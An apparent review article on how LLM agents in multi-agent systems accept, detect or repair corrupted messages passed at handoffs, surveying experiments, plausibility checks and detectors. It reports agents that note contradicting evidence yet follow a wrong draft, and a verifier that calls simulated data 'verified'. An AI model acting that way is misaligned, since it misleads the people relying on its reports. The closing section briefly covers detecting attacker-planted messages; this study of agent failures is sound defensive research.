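# Detecting corrupted messages passed between LLM agents

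## How receiving models treat wrong messages when nothing makes them check

In some AI systems, several large language models (LLMs) work together as agents. Each agent carries out part of a task, often with tools such as a web search or a database, and passes its result to another agent, a step called a handoff. The message may be corrupted, meaning that its content is wrong, incomplete, out of date or about the wrong thing, whatever the cause. The agent that receives it often has no reference, a trusted source such as the original document, to check it against.

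Even a receiver that does have the right documents may accept a corrupted message. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested messages one at a time and found that receiving models do not reliably fall back on their own documents when a message is wrong. Designers of agent pipelines often count on that fallback, expecting the receiver to gain when the sender is right and lose nothing when the sender is wrong. Their expectation resembles a result in decision theory that an extra signal cannot leave a decision-maker worse off if the decision-maker is free to ignore it.

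### A single handoff, with the evidence held fixed

The experiment uses about the smallest multi-agent system there is. One agent drafts an answer with its reasoning, and a second agent reads the draft and gives the final answer. Gong and colleagues crossed two conditions. The receiver either had evidence of its own (the relevant passages, or a description of the database it had to query) or had none. It also either saw the draft or saw a neutral placeholder in the same place in the same prompt. The value of a message under evidence condition s is then

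τ(s) = accuracy with the message shown − accuracy with the message hidden.

The difference Γ = τ(no evidence) − τ(with evidence) measures how far the receiver's own evidence reduces the worth of the message.

The experiment used 750 items from five benchmarks. BIRD tests writing database queries, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA test answering questions that need facts from several passages, and DROP tests close reading of a paragraph. The five receivers were gpt-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. Γ was positive in all 25 pairings of receiver and benchmark. For gpt-4o-mini on HotpotQA, a draft raised the score by 34.3 percentage points when the receiver had no evidence and lowered it by 5.7 points when the receiver had the passages.

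Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that a score on final answers does not show whether an agent rejected a wrong message, revised it or adopted it. An average like that has the same limit, so Gong and colleagues also counted item by item. They ran each receiver on each item three times, with its evidence but no message, and called the item solvable if the receiver answered correctly at least twice. An override is a solvable item that the receiver gets wrong after reading the message.

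The receivers lost 297 of 2,667 solvable items (11.1%) this way. The rate was highest for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD, at 24 of 75 (32%), and lowest for gpt-4o-mini on 2WikiMultihopQA, at 1 of 67 (1.5%).

The 11.1% understates the effect of a bad message, because the 2,667 items include all those on which the sender was right. Where the records show whether the sender had erred, 250 of 279 overrides followed a wrong draft. On BIRD, the sender got 92 queries wrong, and gpt-4o-mini could solve 17 of those alone. After reading the wrong drafts, it lost 11 of the 17 and gained none. These numbers are small, and other receivers did better. On HotpotQA, Kimi K2.6 gave way on only 3 of the 70 items where it was right alone and the draft was wrong. To judge what happens after a corrupted message arrives, a designer needs the rate at which receivers abandon right answers when the draft is wrong, rather than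 the overall rate.

In 77 of 82 audited overrides (94%), the receiver gave the sender's specific wrong answer. Random confusion among, say, five plausible wrong answers would have produced a match about 20% of the time, so the receivers were not simply confused.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the conclusion itself affected accuracy by having another model rewrite the drafts to reach the opposite verdict, while keeping the step-by-step format and most of the cited evidence. On HotpotQA items where the sender had been right, accuracy was 96.0% with the original draft, 90.8% with no draft and 57.0% with the corrupted draft. Where the sender had been wrong, accuracy was 37.0% with the original draft, 57.4% with no draft and 66.7% with the corrected draft. In all 11 pairings they tried, accuracy was higher when the draft's conclusion was right than when it was wrong.

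Those rewrites changed more than a quarter of the words, so a stricter version altered only the final answer line and at most one sentence. With that change alone, gpt-4o-mini lost 12 of 48 correct answers on MuSiQue and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 13 of 51, while Kimi K2.6's results hardly changed. On BIRD, the three receivers together lost one answer in 113, which is odd because BIRD had the highest override rates. Perhaps the whole database analysis in a wrong BIRD draft misleads receivers, rather than its last line.

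Some of these results may not hold in other settings. The sender in the main runs was gpt-4o-mini, a small model that was old by September 2026. Stronger senders made fewer mistakes and so caused fewer overrides, though their mistakes still displaced correct answers. The evidence was ideal, consisting of exactly the right paragraphs or the full database schema. Real retrieval is messier, and nobody has measured whether that makes receivers rely more on the message. Every task had a short answer that a program could mark, and involved a single handoff in which the receiver could not reply to the sender.

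### Several peers who agree

A model can face more pressure to accept a wrong answer when it comes from more than one sender. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open models of seven to nine billion parameters answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six invented peers and asked again. When three peers chose the right option and the other three were split among different wrong ones, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. When all six agreed on one wrong option, the models abandoned 62.9%. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

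The title's claim that misleading is easier than correcting needs qualifying. In the baseline, the right answer already leads each wrong option by three votes to one, so six right votes only extend that lead, while six wrong votes overturn it. The questions a model first got wrong are also likely to be harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge, and the peers gave answers without reasons that might have helped. The average also hides large differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B almost always followed unanimous peers, giving up 95.5% of its correct answers to wrong peers and accepting 98.2% of corrections from right ones. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% and accepted 5.0%, so it mostly kept its own answer whether its peers were right or wrong.

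When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, 56.8% of initially wrong answers also changed to match it. After exchanging messages, six agents can therefore share an error that only some of them began with, so a later reader who takes their agreement as confirmation would be misled.

Wrong messages can spread even when every agent is honest. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) set up debates among three honest agents, some of which had read a false passage. Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer no more often than they adopted any other dissenter's. Its influence came from dissenting more often and from its place in the speaking order. Its peers adopted its answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

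### Cheap remedies

Telling the receiver where a wrong message came from made little difference in tests by Gong and colleagues, who presented the same wrong HotpotQA drafts in four ways. Out of 64 items, gpt-4o-mini lost 17 when the drafts were labeled as a teammate's work, 16 when they were labeled as the output of an unverified tool, 18 with no source given, and 16 when the teammate label came with a line saying that the evidence takes precedence. With no draft, it lost one. The labels also made little difference for DeepSeek-V3.2, while Kimi K2.6 accepted the wrong drafts too rarely for a firm comparison.

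Other experiments do find an effect of source. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that a wrong consensus sways a model more when the peers belong to its own group than when they are outsiders. In the study by Qu and colleagues, giving one of six divided peers a title such as "team leader" raised the loss of correct answers from 15.6% to 20.6%. They report effects near 30 points as the number of titled peers rises from one to five, but the number of peers backing that answer rises in step, so majority size could account for much of the increase. Gong and colleagues may have found something different because they tested drafts, which contain an argument, whereas a bare vote conveys little besides the voter's identity.

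Having the receiver commit to an answer before it sees the message did not help either. On all four question-answering benchmarks, receivers still benefited from correct drafts but also deferred to wrong ones. On BIRD, with the same number of model calls in both arms, gpt-4o-mini dropped 17 correct answers when the second call included the message and 2 when it did not, so the second call itself does not explain the losses.

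Step-by-step reasoning has a mixed record against mistakes that models make naturally. On HotpotQA, it did not significantly reduce overrides for any of four models. The paper's main text and appendix summarise those runs differently (one reports two modest improvements, the other three models essentially unchanged), but both report that GPT-5.4 got worse, from 15% to 32% according to the appendix. On MuSiQue, Kimi K2.6 improved from 14 overrides in 15 eligible items to 10 in 18, still more than half. Reasoning worked well against contradictions that the experimenters had planted, cutting DeepSeek-V3.2's override rate on HotpotQA from 45% to 9%. A defence can therefore look strong in tests with planted errors but do little against natural ones.

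Despite the instruction to write out their reasoning, GPT-5.4 and gpt-4o-mini mostly wrote none, so the remedy was hardly tested on them. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 wrote a good deal, and in nearly all of their 60 overrides they cited the relevant evidence and then followed the sender anyway. One question asked which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the United States. According to the passages, Richter was born in Connecticut and Wang in Hong Kong. DeepSeek-V3.2 noted both facts, remarked that the teammate "oddly picks" Wang, and answered Wang "for consistency". Such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but it does show that the model had read the evidence. *Under the Influence* (2026) similarly concludes that models taking advice while acting in simulated environments can evaluate the actions an advisor proposes and still follow bad advice, which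 it calls "trustful naivety".

Reasoning prompts can also make models more resistant to wrong answers but less open to correct ones. When Qu and colleagues asked models to reconsider, the loss of correct answers under unanimous wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, but successful corrections also fell from 52.7% to 33.4%. The prompt mostly sent models back to their first answer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) plots resistance, how often a model keeps a correct answer under wrong peer pressure, against receptivity, how often it accepts a correct peer answer after a mistake. Six methods raised one but lowered the other. Reasoning raised both, but only on exam subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer themselves. The HotpotQA result doesn't fit this pattern well, because the receivers there could work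 out the answers too. Perhaps a draft with its own reasoning is harder to dismiss than a bare claim that everyone else disagrees.

In experiments by Gong and colleagues, warning the receiver that a message might contain errors helped less than telling it which claim conflicted with which piece of evidence. Pointing to an invented conflict did not help, so receivers seem to respond to the specific details of a warning.

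A general warning worked better in experiments by Becker and colleagues, who tested agents on commonsense, factual and moral questions. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant or empty text usually lowered it by 6 at most. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the extra information might be unreliable. In debates where all three agents had read the false passage, this recovered up to 18 points when the agents voted and up to 28 when the last speaker's answer was final, with no significant loss when the passage was true. Two differences from the handoff experiment may explain the better result. The warning referred to one clearly marked passage, and the agents could rely on their own background knowledge without having to reconcile a second document. The debates also used the passages that two judging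 models had confirmed as misleading, which left more lost accuracy to recover.

### Replies about the wrong thing

So far the receiver could only use or ignore the message, but in many systems it can also ask again. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnCoBench, a benchmark of 1,000 groups of tasks, to test whether agents do. In each, a main agent must decide which of three candidates, if any, meets a list of conditions, and then compute a figure for that candidate. The facts it needs are in the private records of several other agents. A program checks that the full evidence gives a single answer, and that the answer can't be determined if any necessary agent's information is hidden.

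Every task comes in four versions. In the reliable version, all colleagues answer properly. In the other three, one necessary colleague fails at the first request.

In one task, a mining company wants to appoint a director, and the rules require a background clearance from March 2026. The candidate, Marcus Vance, passed in March and failed in April. The misaligned reply reports that he did not pass the April check, which is true but irrelevant to the March requirement. The incomplete version concerns another rule, which requires at least 12 years of underground experience. The colleague reports "between 5 and 30 years" when the record shows 17. In the missing version, the colleague does not reply. The main agent can get the right fact in every case if it asks.

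Results for seven of the thirteen models, as percentages of tasks correct:

| Main agent | Reliable | Misaligned | Incomplete | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| Hy4 | 98.8 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 14.5 | 73.8 | 89.3 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1 | 45.5 | 90.5 | 51.9 |
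| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5 | 7.7 | 47.5 | 76.1 |

A missing reply is the easiest fault to deal with because it is obvious. Most models asked again and lost little accuracy, though they took longer. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 2.18 rounds of interaction to 4.97, with much of that time spent waiting. A fluent reply about the wrong month is harder to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are within two points of each other when the other agents are reliable and 45 points apart when one of those agents answers a different question, so skill at the task is a poor guide to which model will catch the mismatch.

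In the interaction records, Claude Opus 5 followed up on misaligned replies in 90.8% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 46.6%. Each rate is within one percentage point of that model's accuracy, which suggests that most of the lost accuracy comes from not asking rather than from mishandling the corrected fact. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made no corrective follow-up in 86.7% of its runs.

An agent that doesn't follow up may have missed the mismatch, or it may have seen it and carried on. To tell which, Huang and colleagues paused the run after the faulty reply and gave the main agent progressively fuller hints: that some earlier exchange needed repair, which exchange it was, what was wrong with it, and finally what to do. If the agent recovers once it is told that something is wrong, it had failed to notice the mismatch. If it still fails after being told what to ask, it has trouble with the repair or with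 revising its answer afterwards.

On misaligned replies, four of six open-weight models came close to their scores with reliable colleagues as the hints grew more specific. These four had trouble spotting the fault and choosing a remedy. The other two, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3.5-9B, scored far lower than with reliable colleagues even when given full instructions. Incomplete replies were easier to handle, and all six models did nearly as well as with reliable colleagues once they were told what to request. GPT-5.6 Sol was not one of the six, so it is still unknown whether it fails to detect the wrong month or detects it and continues anyway.

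Adding the general warning "Some role agents may be unreliable" to the instructions of four models changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points, whether colleagues were reliable or there was a single fault. Gemma 4 31B went from 11.6% to 13.8% on misaligned replies, compared with about 90% when colleagues were reliable. Unlike the sentence Becker et al. used, this warning does not point to any particular text. An agent that doubts a reply still lacks the March record, and has to work out whom to ask and what to ask for.

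Faults also compound. When one colleague gave misaligned evidence, another left out a value and a third did not answer, the reported share of tasks answered correctly ranged from 4.7% for Qwen3.5-9B to 45.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6%.

These constructed tasks are tidier than office life, and in one respect they make errors easier for the receiver to catch. The misaligned reply in the mining example explicitly mentions "April", so the receiver can detect the error by comparing the reply with the original request, without an outside source. If the colleague had reported April's result as March's, that comparison would not have revealed the error.

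### Evidence nobody used

In failed runs outside such experiments, agents often had evidence of an error but did not act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from two public collections and looked in each for the earliest error that led to the failure. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs. In 41, the evidence was in some agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued as before. For example, one verifier observed that the distances to a set of gyms were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

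Very often the evidence did not even arrive late. In 32 runs it was already there when the error entered.

Even when a deviation was flagged, which happened in 29 runs, the response never fully removed the false belief or faulty plan behind it. Typically the agent replanned and changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form. Similarly, in the 60 reasoning traces from the handoff experiment, the receivers cited the right passage but gave answers that contradicted it.

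In a smaller group of failures, the receivers had much less information they could use to detect the error. In 10 runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task at the first handoff. The team never saw the real question, so it could have done everything else properly and still failed.

These counts rely on annotations by Claude, an AI model, and no human has yet checked a sample of its labels for agreement. In the runs that also have human labels, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human-marked decisive step 59% of the time, though the two labels measure slightly different things. A more important limitation is that the sample includes only failed runs by design, so it leaves out runs in which an agent noticed a contradiction, acted on it and succeeded. The figure of 7 in 68 therefore describes failed runs, not how often agents use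 contradicting evidence overall.

### When the receiver would have been wrong anyway

Against all of this stands the reason for sending messages at all. Receivers are often wrong by themselves, and a message can put them right. Gong and colleagues give the counts for each receiver, and added up over four of their benchmarks (all but DROP, with the receiver's own evidence present) they look like this:

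| Receiver | Right alone | Lost after the message | Wrong alone | Gained after the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 361 | 43 | 269 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 388 | 50 | 242 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 455 | 76 | 175 | 27 |
| GLM-5 | 483 | 54 | 147 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 497 | 51 | 133 | 17 |
| All five | 2,184 | 274 | 966 | 202 |

Messages led receivers to answer correctly on about 21% of the items they would have missed, and incorrectly on about 12.5% of those they would have got right. Since receivers with good evidence are right more often than wrong, the smaller rate applies to more items, and the two effects roughly cancel. Gong and colleagues estimate the average value of a message to a receiver with evidence at −0.6 percentage points (confidence interval −4.1 to +3.3).

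On balance, messages helped the two receivers that were weakest alone, which gained 146 items and lost 93, and hurt the three stronger ones, which gained 56 and lost 181. All five read drafts by gpt-4o-mini, and a receiver that knows more than its sender can gain few correct answers from a message but lose many. Messages help more when the sender is good. On DROP, where over 80% of the drafts were right, four of the five receivers did better with the message than without it, and gpt-4o-mini rose from 63.6% to 86.8%. With GPT-5.4 as the sender on MuSiQue, messages added 29.3 points even though the receiver had the passages.

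A wrong message can still help the receiver. When Kimi K2.6 wrote the drafts for MuSiQue, its 87 wrong drafts raised the receiver's score by 10.5 points on average. They lowered the score by 22.8 points on the 18 items the receiver could solve alone, as the other results would predict, but raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. In most of the cases that improved, the draft's reasoning contained the correct answer, and Kimi K2.6 had looked up the right facts before drawing the wrong conclusion from them. A receiver that discards such a message because its conclusion is false also loses the correct answer. Removing every message, right or wrong, lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks where Gong and colleagues tried it.

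## Plausibility checks on a single message

The easiest way for a receiver to decide which messages to believe is to compare each message's claims with what it already expects. This requires no second agent or source document, but it catches only errors that look unusual, and what looks unusual depends on how much the receiver knows.

### From a message to a flag

The check first splits the message into claims that can be right or wrong separately. "Costs rose 9% to 68 million dollars" contains two, a level and a rate of change. For each claim, the receiver writes down the value it expects, ideally as a range, before it sees the sender's value. A program can blank out the number, so that the receiver reads "costs were ___ million dollars" and replies "between 42 and 78". Ordinary code then flags the claim if the reported value is outside that range.

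The order matters because models judge claims differently after reading other text, even text on another subject. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) tested five models on true and false claims about wind energy, with and without first reading unrelated passages. All five accepted more false claims after reading the passages, and acceptance rose by 14.2 percentage points more for false claims than for true ones. None of the passages stated the false claims or gave evidence about them. A message that states a false value and argues for it could well have a stronger effect.

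Some evaluation prompts already require a model to write its own answer first. In Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one model judges the answers of others, the prompt tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the candidates. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reprints this prompt. In the handoff experiments by Gong and colleagues, committing to an answer first did not protect receivers, but they could still change their answers after reading the message. If code compares the receiver's first answer with the message and flags a mismatch, a persuasive message cannot remove the flag, although the receiver may still ignore it.

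Some expectations can be checked without a model, using simple rules about range, unit, sign and order of magnitude. A share of a total lies between 0 and 100%, a headcount is never negative, and a company that spent 60 million dollars last year almost certainly did not spend 60 billion this year. These rules take almost no compute to run, and their results don't depend on how confidently the sender writes. They catch misplaced decimal points and thousands reported as millions, but little else. For example, a colleague in UnCoBench reported a clearance check from April instead of March, and that message would pass all of these rules.

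A model asked to judge plausibility can check claims that no written rule covers, and it can account for the industry, the year and the size of the company. But nobody can directly inspect what it treats as normal or the threshold at which it flags a claim.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that a fraction b of incoming claims are corrupted (the base rate), and that the check flags a share d of the corrupted claims and a share f of the sound ones. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a flagged claim is corrupted:

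odds after a flag = b/(1 − b) × d/f

The first factor is the odds before the check. The second, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is. A check that flags 80% of corrupted claims and 80% of sound ones has a ratio of 1, so its flags carry no information. For a claim that passes, the likelihood ratio is (1 − d)/(1 − f).

In an invented example, a receiver expects true monthly costs to follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 9. It flags any report below 42 or above 78, and about 5% of true costs fall outside those limits. If a faulty sender adds 8 to every figure, its reports center on 68 and the rule flags about 14% of them. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3, meaning that a faulty sender's report is about three times as likely to be flagged as a correct one.

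If one report in ten has this fault, then of 1,000 reports the rule flags about 14 of the 100 corrupted ones and about 41 of the 900 sound ones. About three in four flags are therefore false alarms. Passing the check is even less informative, since it lowers the chance that a report is corrupted only from 10% to about 9%.

Tightening the limit from 18 to 9 doesn't solve the problem, because the rule then flags 32% of the true reports along with nearly half of the shifted ones, and the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.5. The check works better when the error is larger or the receiver is better informed. With the original limit, it flags 91% of reports that are 30 too high. If the receiver could predict costs with a standard deviation of 3, flagging anything more than 6 from its prediction would catch the shift of 8 about 75% of the time and still flag only 5% of true values.

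The receiver's expectation can also be centered on the wrong value. If the receiver expects costs of around 75, with the original width, it flags 37% of true reports. If a sender inflated every figure by 15, its reports would match that expectation exactly, and the receiver would flag only 5% of them.

### Altered figures in company accounts

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested plausibility judgments on real financial figures. In their four-agent pipeline, a researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into a 300–500-word narrative, and a reviewer checks the narrative for internal consistency. Each later agent sees only the previous agent's text. On 140 questions from the FinanceBench benchmark, a program altered 346 figures in the researcher's output before the analyst read it, shifting dollar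 amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

Judging models then read the researcher's output, where the altered figures were still plain numbers, and flagged whatever looked suspicious. They had no reference. GPT-4o caught 72.0% of the alterations. For four other models, Singh and Pawar also give the share caught by type of figure:

| Judge | All 346 | Dollar amounts (270) | Other large numbers (27) | Percentages (49) |
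|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 51.4% | 49.3% | 37.0% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% | 69.6% | 55.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.7% | 71.1% | 85.2% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.0% | 85.6% | 81.5% | 98.0% |

Every model detected errors in percentages more easily than errors in dollar amounts. According to the paper, a large company's costs can plausibly differ by tens of percent, so a wrong amount still looks normal. Its example is Boeing's cost of goods sold, reported as $71.2 billion when the true figure was $63.1 billion. (This 12.8% change is slightly smaller than any the program was set to make.) A change of several percentage points often stands out more, because it can double a profit margin or turn growth into decline. The models may also have caught some errors by recomputing a percentage from two other figures in the message, which tests consistency rather than plausibility.

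Singh and Pawar report d for the judges but not the false-alarm rate f, so their table doesn't show how strongly a flag indicated an altered figure. Qwen3.5-397B may have been the best at telling true figures from altered ones, or it may just have flagged figures more often.

### How far a stronger judge helps

The same paper argues that detection without a reference has a structural limit. No model came close to 100%, and the upper end of the best model's confidence interval was 90.5%. A limit must exist in cases where a false value is exactly as likely as a true one given the information the receiver has, because no amount of reasoning can separate them. But company filings are public, and a larger model may have memorized more of them. A rise from 51% to 87% between models suggests that the limit depends on what the model has memorized, at least for public facts. Memorizing more won't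 help with a figure that exists only in a private database.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran a similar test on newer judges in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, this time counting false alarms. They gave three models 1,100 claims that people had checked against source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The choice of judge made far less difference than the document did, although the most expensive model costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a plateau over a narrow range of judges, not a limit on what a better model could do.

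The false alarms are more troubling. Judges working without the source marked 73–80% of the text in error-free answers as wrong. On news summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones, a likelihood ratio of less than 1.2. If 10% of sentences are wrong, a flagged sentence then has about an 11% chance of being wrong. Given the article, the judgeflagged slightly fewer of the wrong sentences, about 85%, but only 31% of the correct ones, which would raise that chance to about 23%. (A small language model matched the judge's complaints to sentences, and it was lenient in both conditions.) If GPT-4o objected this freely to the financial figures, many of the hits in its 72% would be due to chance.

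Other judges err the opposite way. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three models, including GPT-6 Luna, rated explanations of why a request had failed. Given the case and the requester's goal, and asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated explanations that would get the request allowed from those that would not. Their AUROC, the chance that a random good explanation outscores a random bad one, was 0.56–0.62, where 0.5 is guessing.

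The judges did much better with a more specific question. When asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.67. That question is closer to what the test scored, which accounts for some of the gain, but the judge could still work out the answer from the case itself. "Is this correct?" gives a model far less to go on, and a receiver that uses it may pass nearly everything or flag nearly everything, depending on the task.

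Some errors look like good behavior. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answers that the retrieved passages don't include this information. But one of the passages gives a range of $100–$300 per square foot. The judge saw only the answer and found nothing wrong in three separate runs, as most people would, because a careful system declines to guess when it lacks information.

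Flags from a judge that lacks context can also make a message worse if the sender acts on them. Kumar and colleagues returned a judge's complaints to the model that had written the text and asked it to revise. On instruction-following tasks, when the judge could not see the instructions, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Asking the model to revise without giving it any complaints raised the share to 87%. Most real systems would not hide the whole task from the judge, but answers also got worse on question answering, where the judge saw the question and lacked only the source material.

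### Judging what one could have answered

An LLM judge's ability to recognize a wrong answer depends heavily on whether it could have answered the question correctly itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 hard questions with reference answers. Experts then graded 1,200 responses from six language models to these questions and to a set of math and reasoning problems. Because the judges had also answered the questions, the researchers could split each judge's verdicts by whether its own answer was correct.

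Cohen's kappa measures each model's agreement with the experts and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two responses without a reference, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it could not. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 0.67 and −0.08. GPT-4o's kappa fell to 0.46 and 0.16 when it judged one response at a time, which is closer to a receiver's position.

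Those judges are old now, but newer ones can fail in the same way. A judge without a reference answer has to solve the problem itself, at least roughly, and compare its solution with the message. If its solution is wrong, it will tend to reject correct messages and accept ones that make the same mistake.

This also complicates the advice to form an expectation first. When GPT-4o used its own written answer as a reference, its kappa on pairs rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it couldn't. On questions GPT-4o could answer, deliberately wrong references cut average agreement across the judges from 0.46 without a reference to 0.21. Correct references written by people raised GPT-4o's kappa to 0.83 on the questions it had failed. With such a reference, the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o could without one. So the receiver should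 state a wide range when unsure, and treat a claim it has no basis to judge as unchecked, not as passed.

A model can be confident and wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in several equivalent forms. About 60% of the wrong answers were ones the model gave consistently across these forms, so asking the receiver again what it expects would often produce the same mistake. The two models also shared these stable errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. A receiver built on one model may therefore find the other's false claim plausible because it makes the same error.

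The risk is probably greater when sender and receiver run on the same model. Krumdick and colleagues found that LLM judges accepted incorrect responses more often when the judges had written those responses themselves.

### Checking before the figures become prose

In the financial pipeline, the altered figures became harder for the judge to detect as they passed through the stages. Singh and Pawar checked the output of every stage with both the GPT-4o judge and a program that compared the numbers with the benchmark's reference data and the researcher's original output.

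| Output checked | GPT-4o judge, no reference | Program with reference data | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection drops most at the first handoff, where the analyst turns raw amounts into growth rates and ratios. A reader who sees only "costs rose 13%" has to work backwards to find the false amount behind it. Detection drops again when the writer adds an explanation, such as supply-chain trouble, that makes the number sound expected. The paper says that every altered figure was detectable at the first stage, but its own rate of 97.7% means that about eight were detected only later.

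Some of the judge's misses may be altered figures that had already dropped out of the text, which would explain part of the decline. In a related run without any checks, nearly 40% of the altered figures had disappeared by the end, though the rate here may have been different.

That related run was part of an experiment on when to check. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles, Singh and Pawar compared no checking, a single check after the last agent, and checks called "gates" at each of the three handoffs. The gates marked false values and passed corrections to the next agent. With no check, altered figures survived in 60.7% of the possible places in the final reports, and 18.6% of reports were free of them. These rates were 58.4% and 20.0% with a final check, and 16.2% and 68.6% with gates.

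All of these checks compared numbers against known correct values, with a 2% tolerance, and made one false alarm in 266 interventions. The experiment therefore shows the value of checking early, but it doesn't directly test plausibility judgments, which miss more errors and raise far more false alarms. It also doesn't isolate the effect of timing as well as the paper claims. The final check could detect an error but had no later agent to correct it, so the gates had an advantage in repair as well as in timing. A final check that could send the report back might have done much better than 58.4%.

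From the gates' results, Singh and Pawar build a model of survival. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares of altered figures that escape each gate, the share that survives all three is

s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The measured figure was 16.2%, and the paper attributes the gap to reformatted numbers that the gates failed to match. A deeper problem is that the formula multiplies the shares, which assumes that a gate is just as likely to catch an altered figure if the previous gate missed it. If so, the gates together should have caught 89% of the alterations, but they caught 76.9%. The first alone caught 75.4%, and the other two added only about five figures that it had missed. Checks of the same kind tend to miss the same errors, so extra gates catch fewer errors than the formula predicts.

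The escape rate of 89.3% at the last gate is also misleading, because it counts altered figures that were no longer in the text. Only 24.6% of the original 346 remained by that point, and the gate flagged 10.7% of the 346, or more than two in five of those that remained. The paper presents the rate as a sign that errors embedded in prose are almost impossible to recover, but in the earlier experiment the program with reference data still found 67.1% of the alterations in the reviewer's output.

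These objections don't change the practical advice to put the most effort into checking the first handoff, leaving aside the resources needed to check every one. GPT-4o's fall from 72.0% to 50.9% suggests that this advice also applies to plausibility checks. The paper also projects that Qwen3.5-397B would catch only 60–65% at the last stage, but it extrapolates this figure from the decline of other checks.

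A model scored the final reports for quality without access to the true figures. It gave the gated reports 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those with only a final check. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the next agent had removed the false number without replacing it with the correct one, leaving a gap. The scorer lowered the score for these gaps but could not detect the false numbers in the more fluent reports.

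### Signals inside the receiver

Besides using the verdict a model states after reading a message, researchers have looked for signs of error in its attention (the weight it gives each earlier word as it reads) and its activations (the numbers its layers compute).

A-Trust, introduced in *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025), is the most direct attempt to check messages between agents. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads the message along with the receiver's task. For each of the model's 32 attention heads (parallel units that each weigh the text differently), the method averages the attention paid to the message. Six simple classifiers use those 32 numbers to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The classifiers were trained on more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message had exactly one of these faults.

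A-Trust flagged 77–90% of messages that attackers had planted or altered, across four kinds of task and three ways of connecting the agents. Asking a model for its verdict caught 50–68%, and perplexity, a measure of how surprising the wording is to a model, caught 43–65%. A-Trust also flagged 7–10% of clean messages, counting only questions that the system answered correctly.

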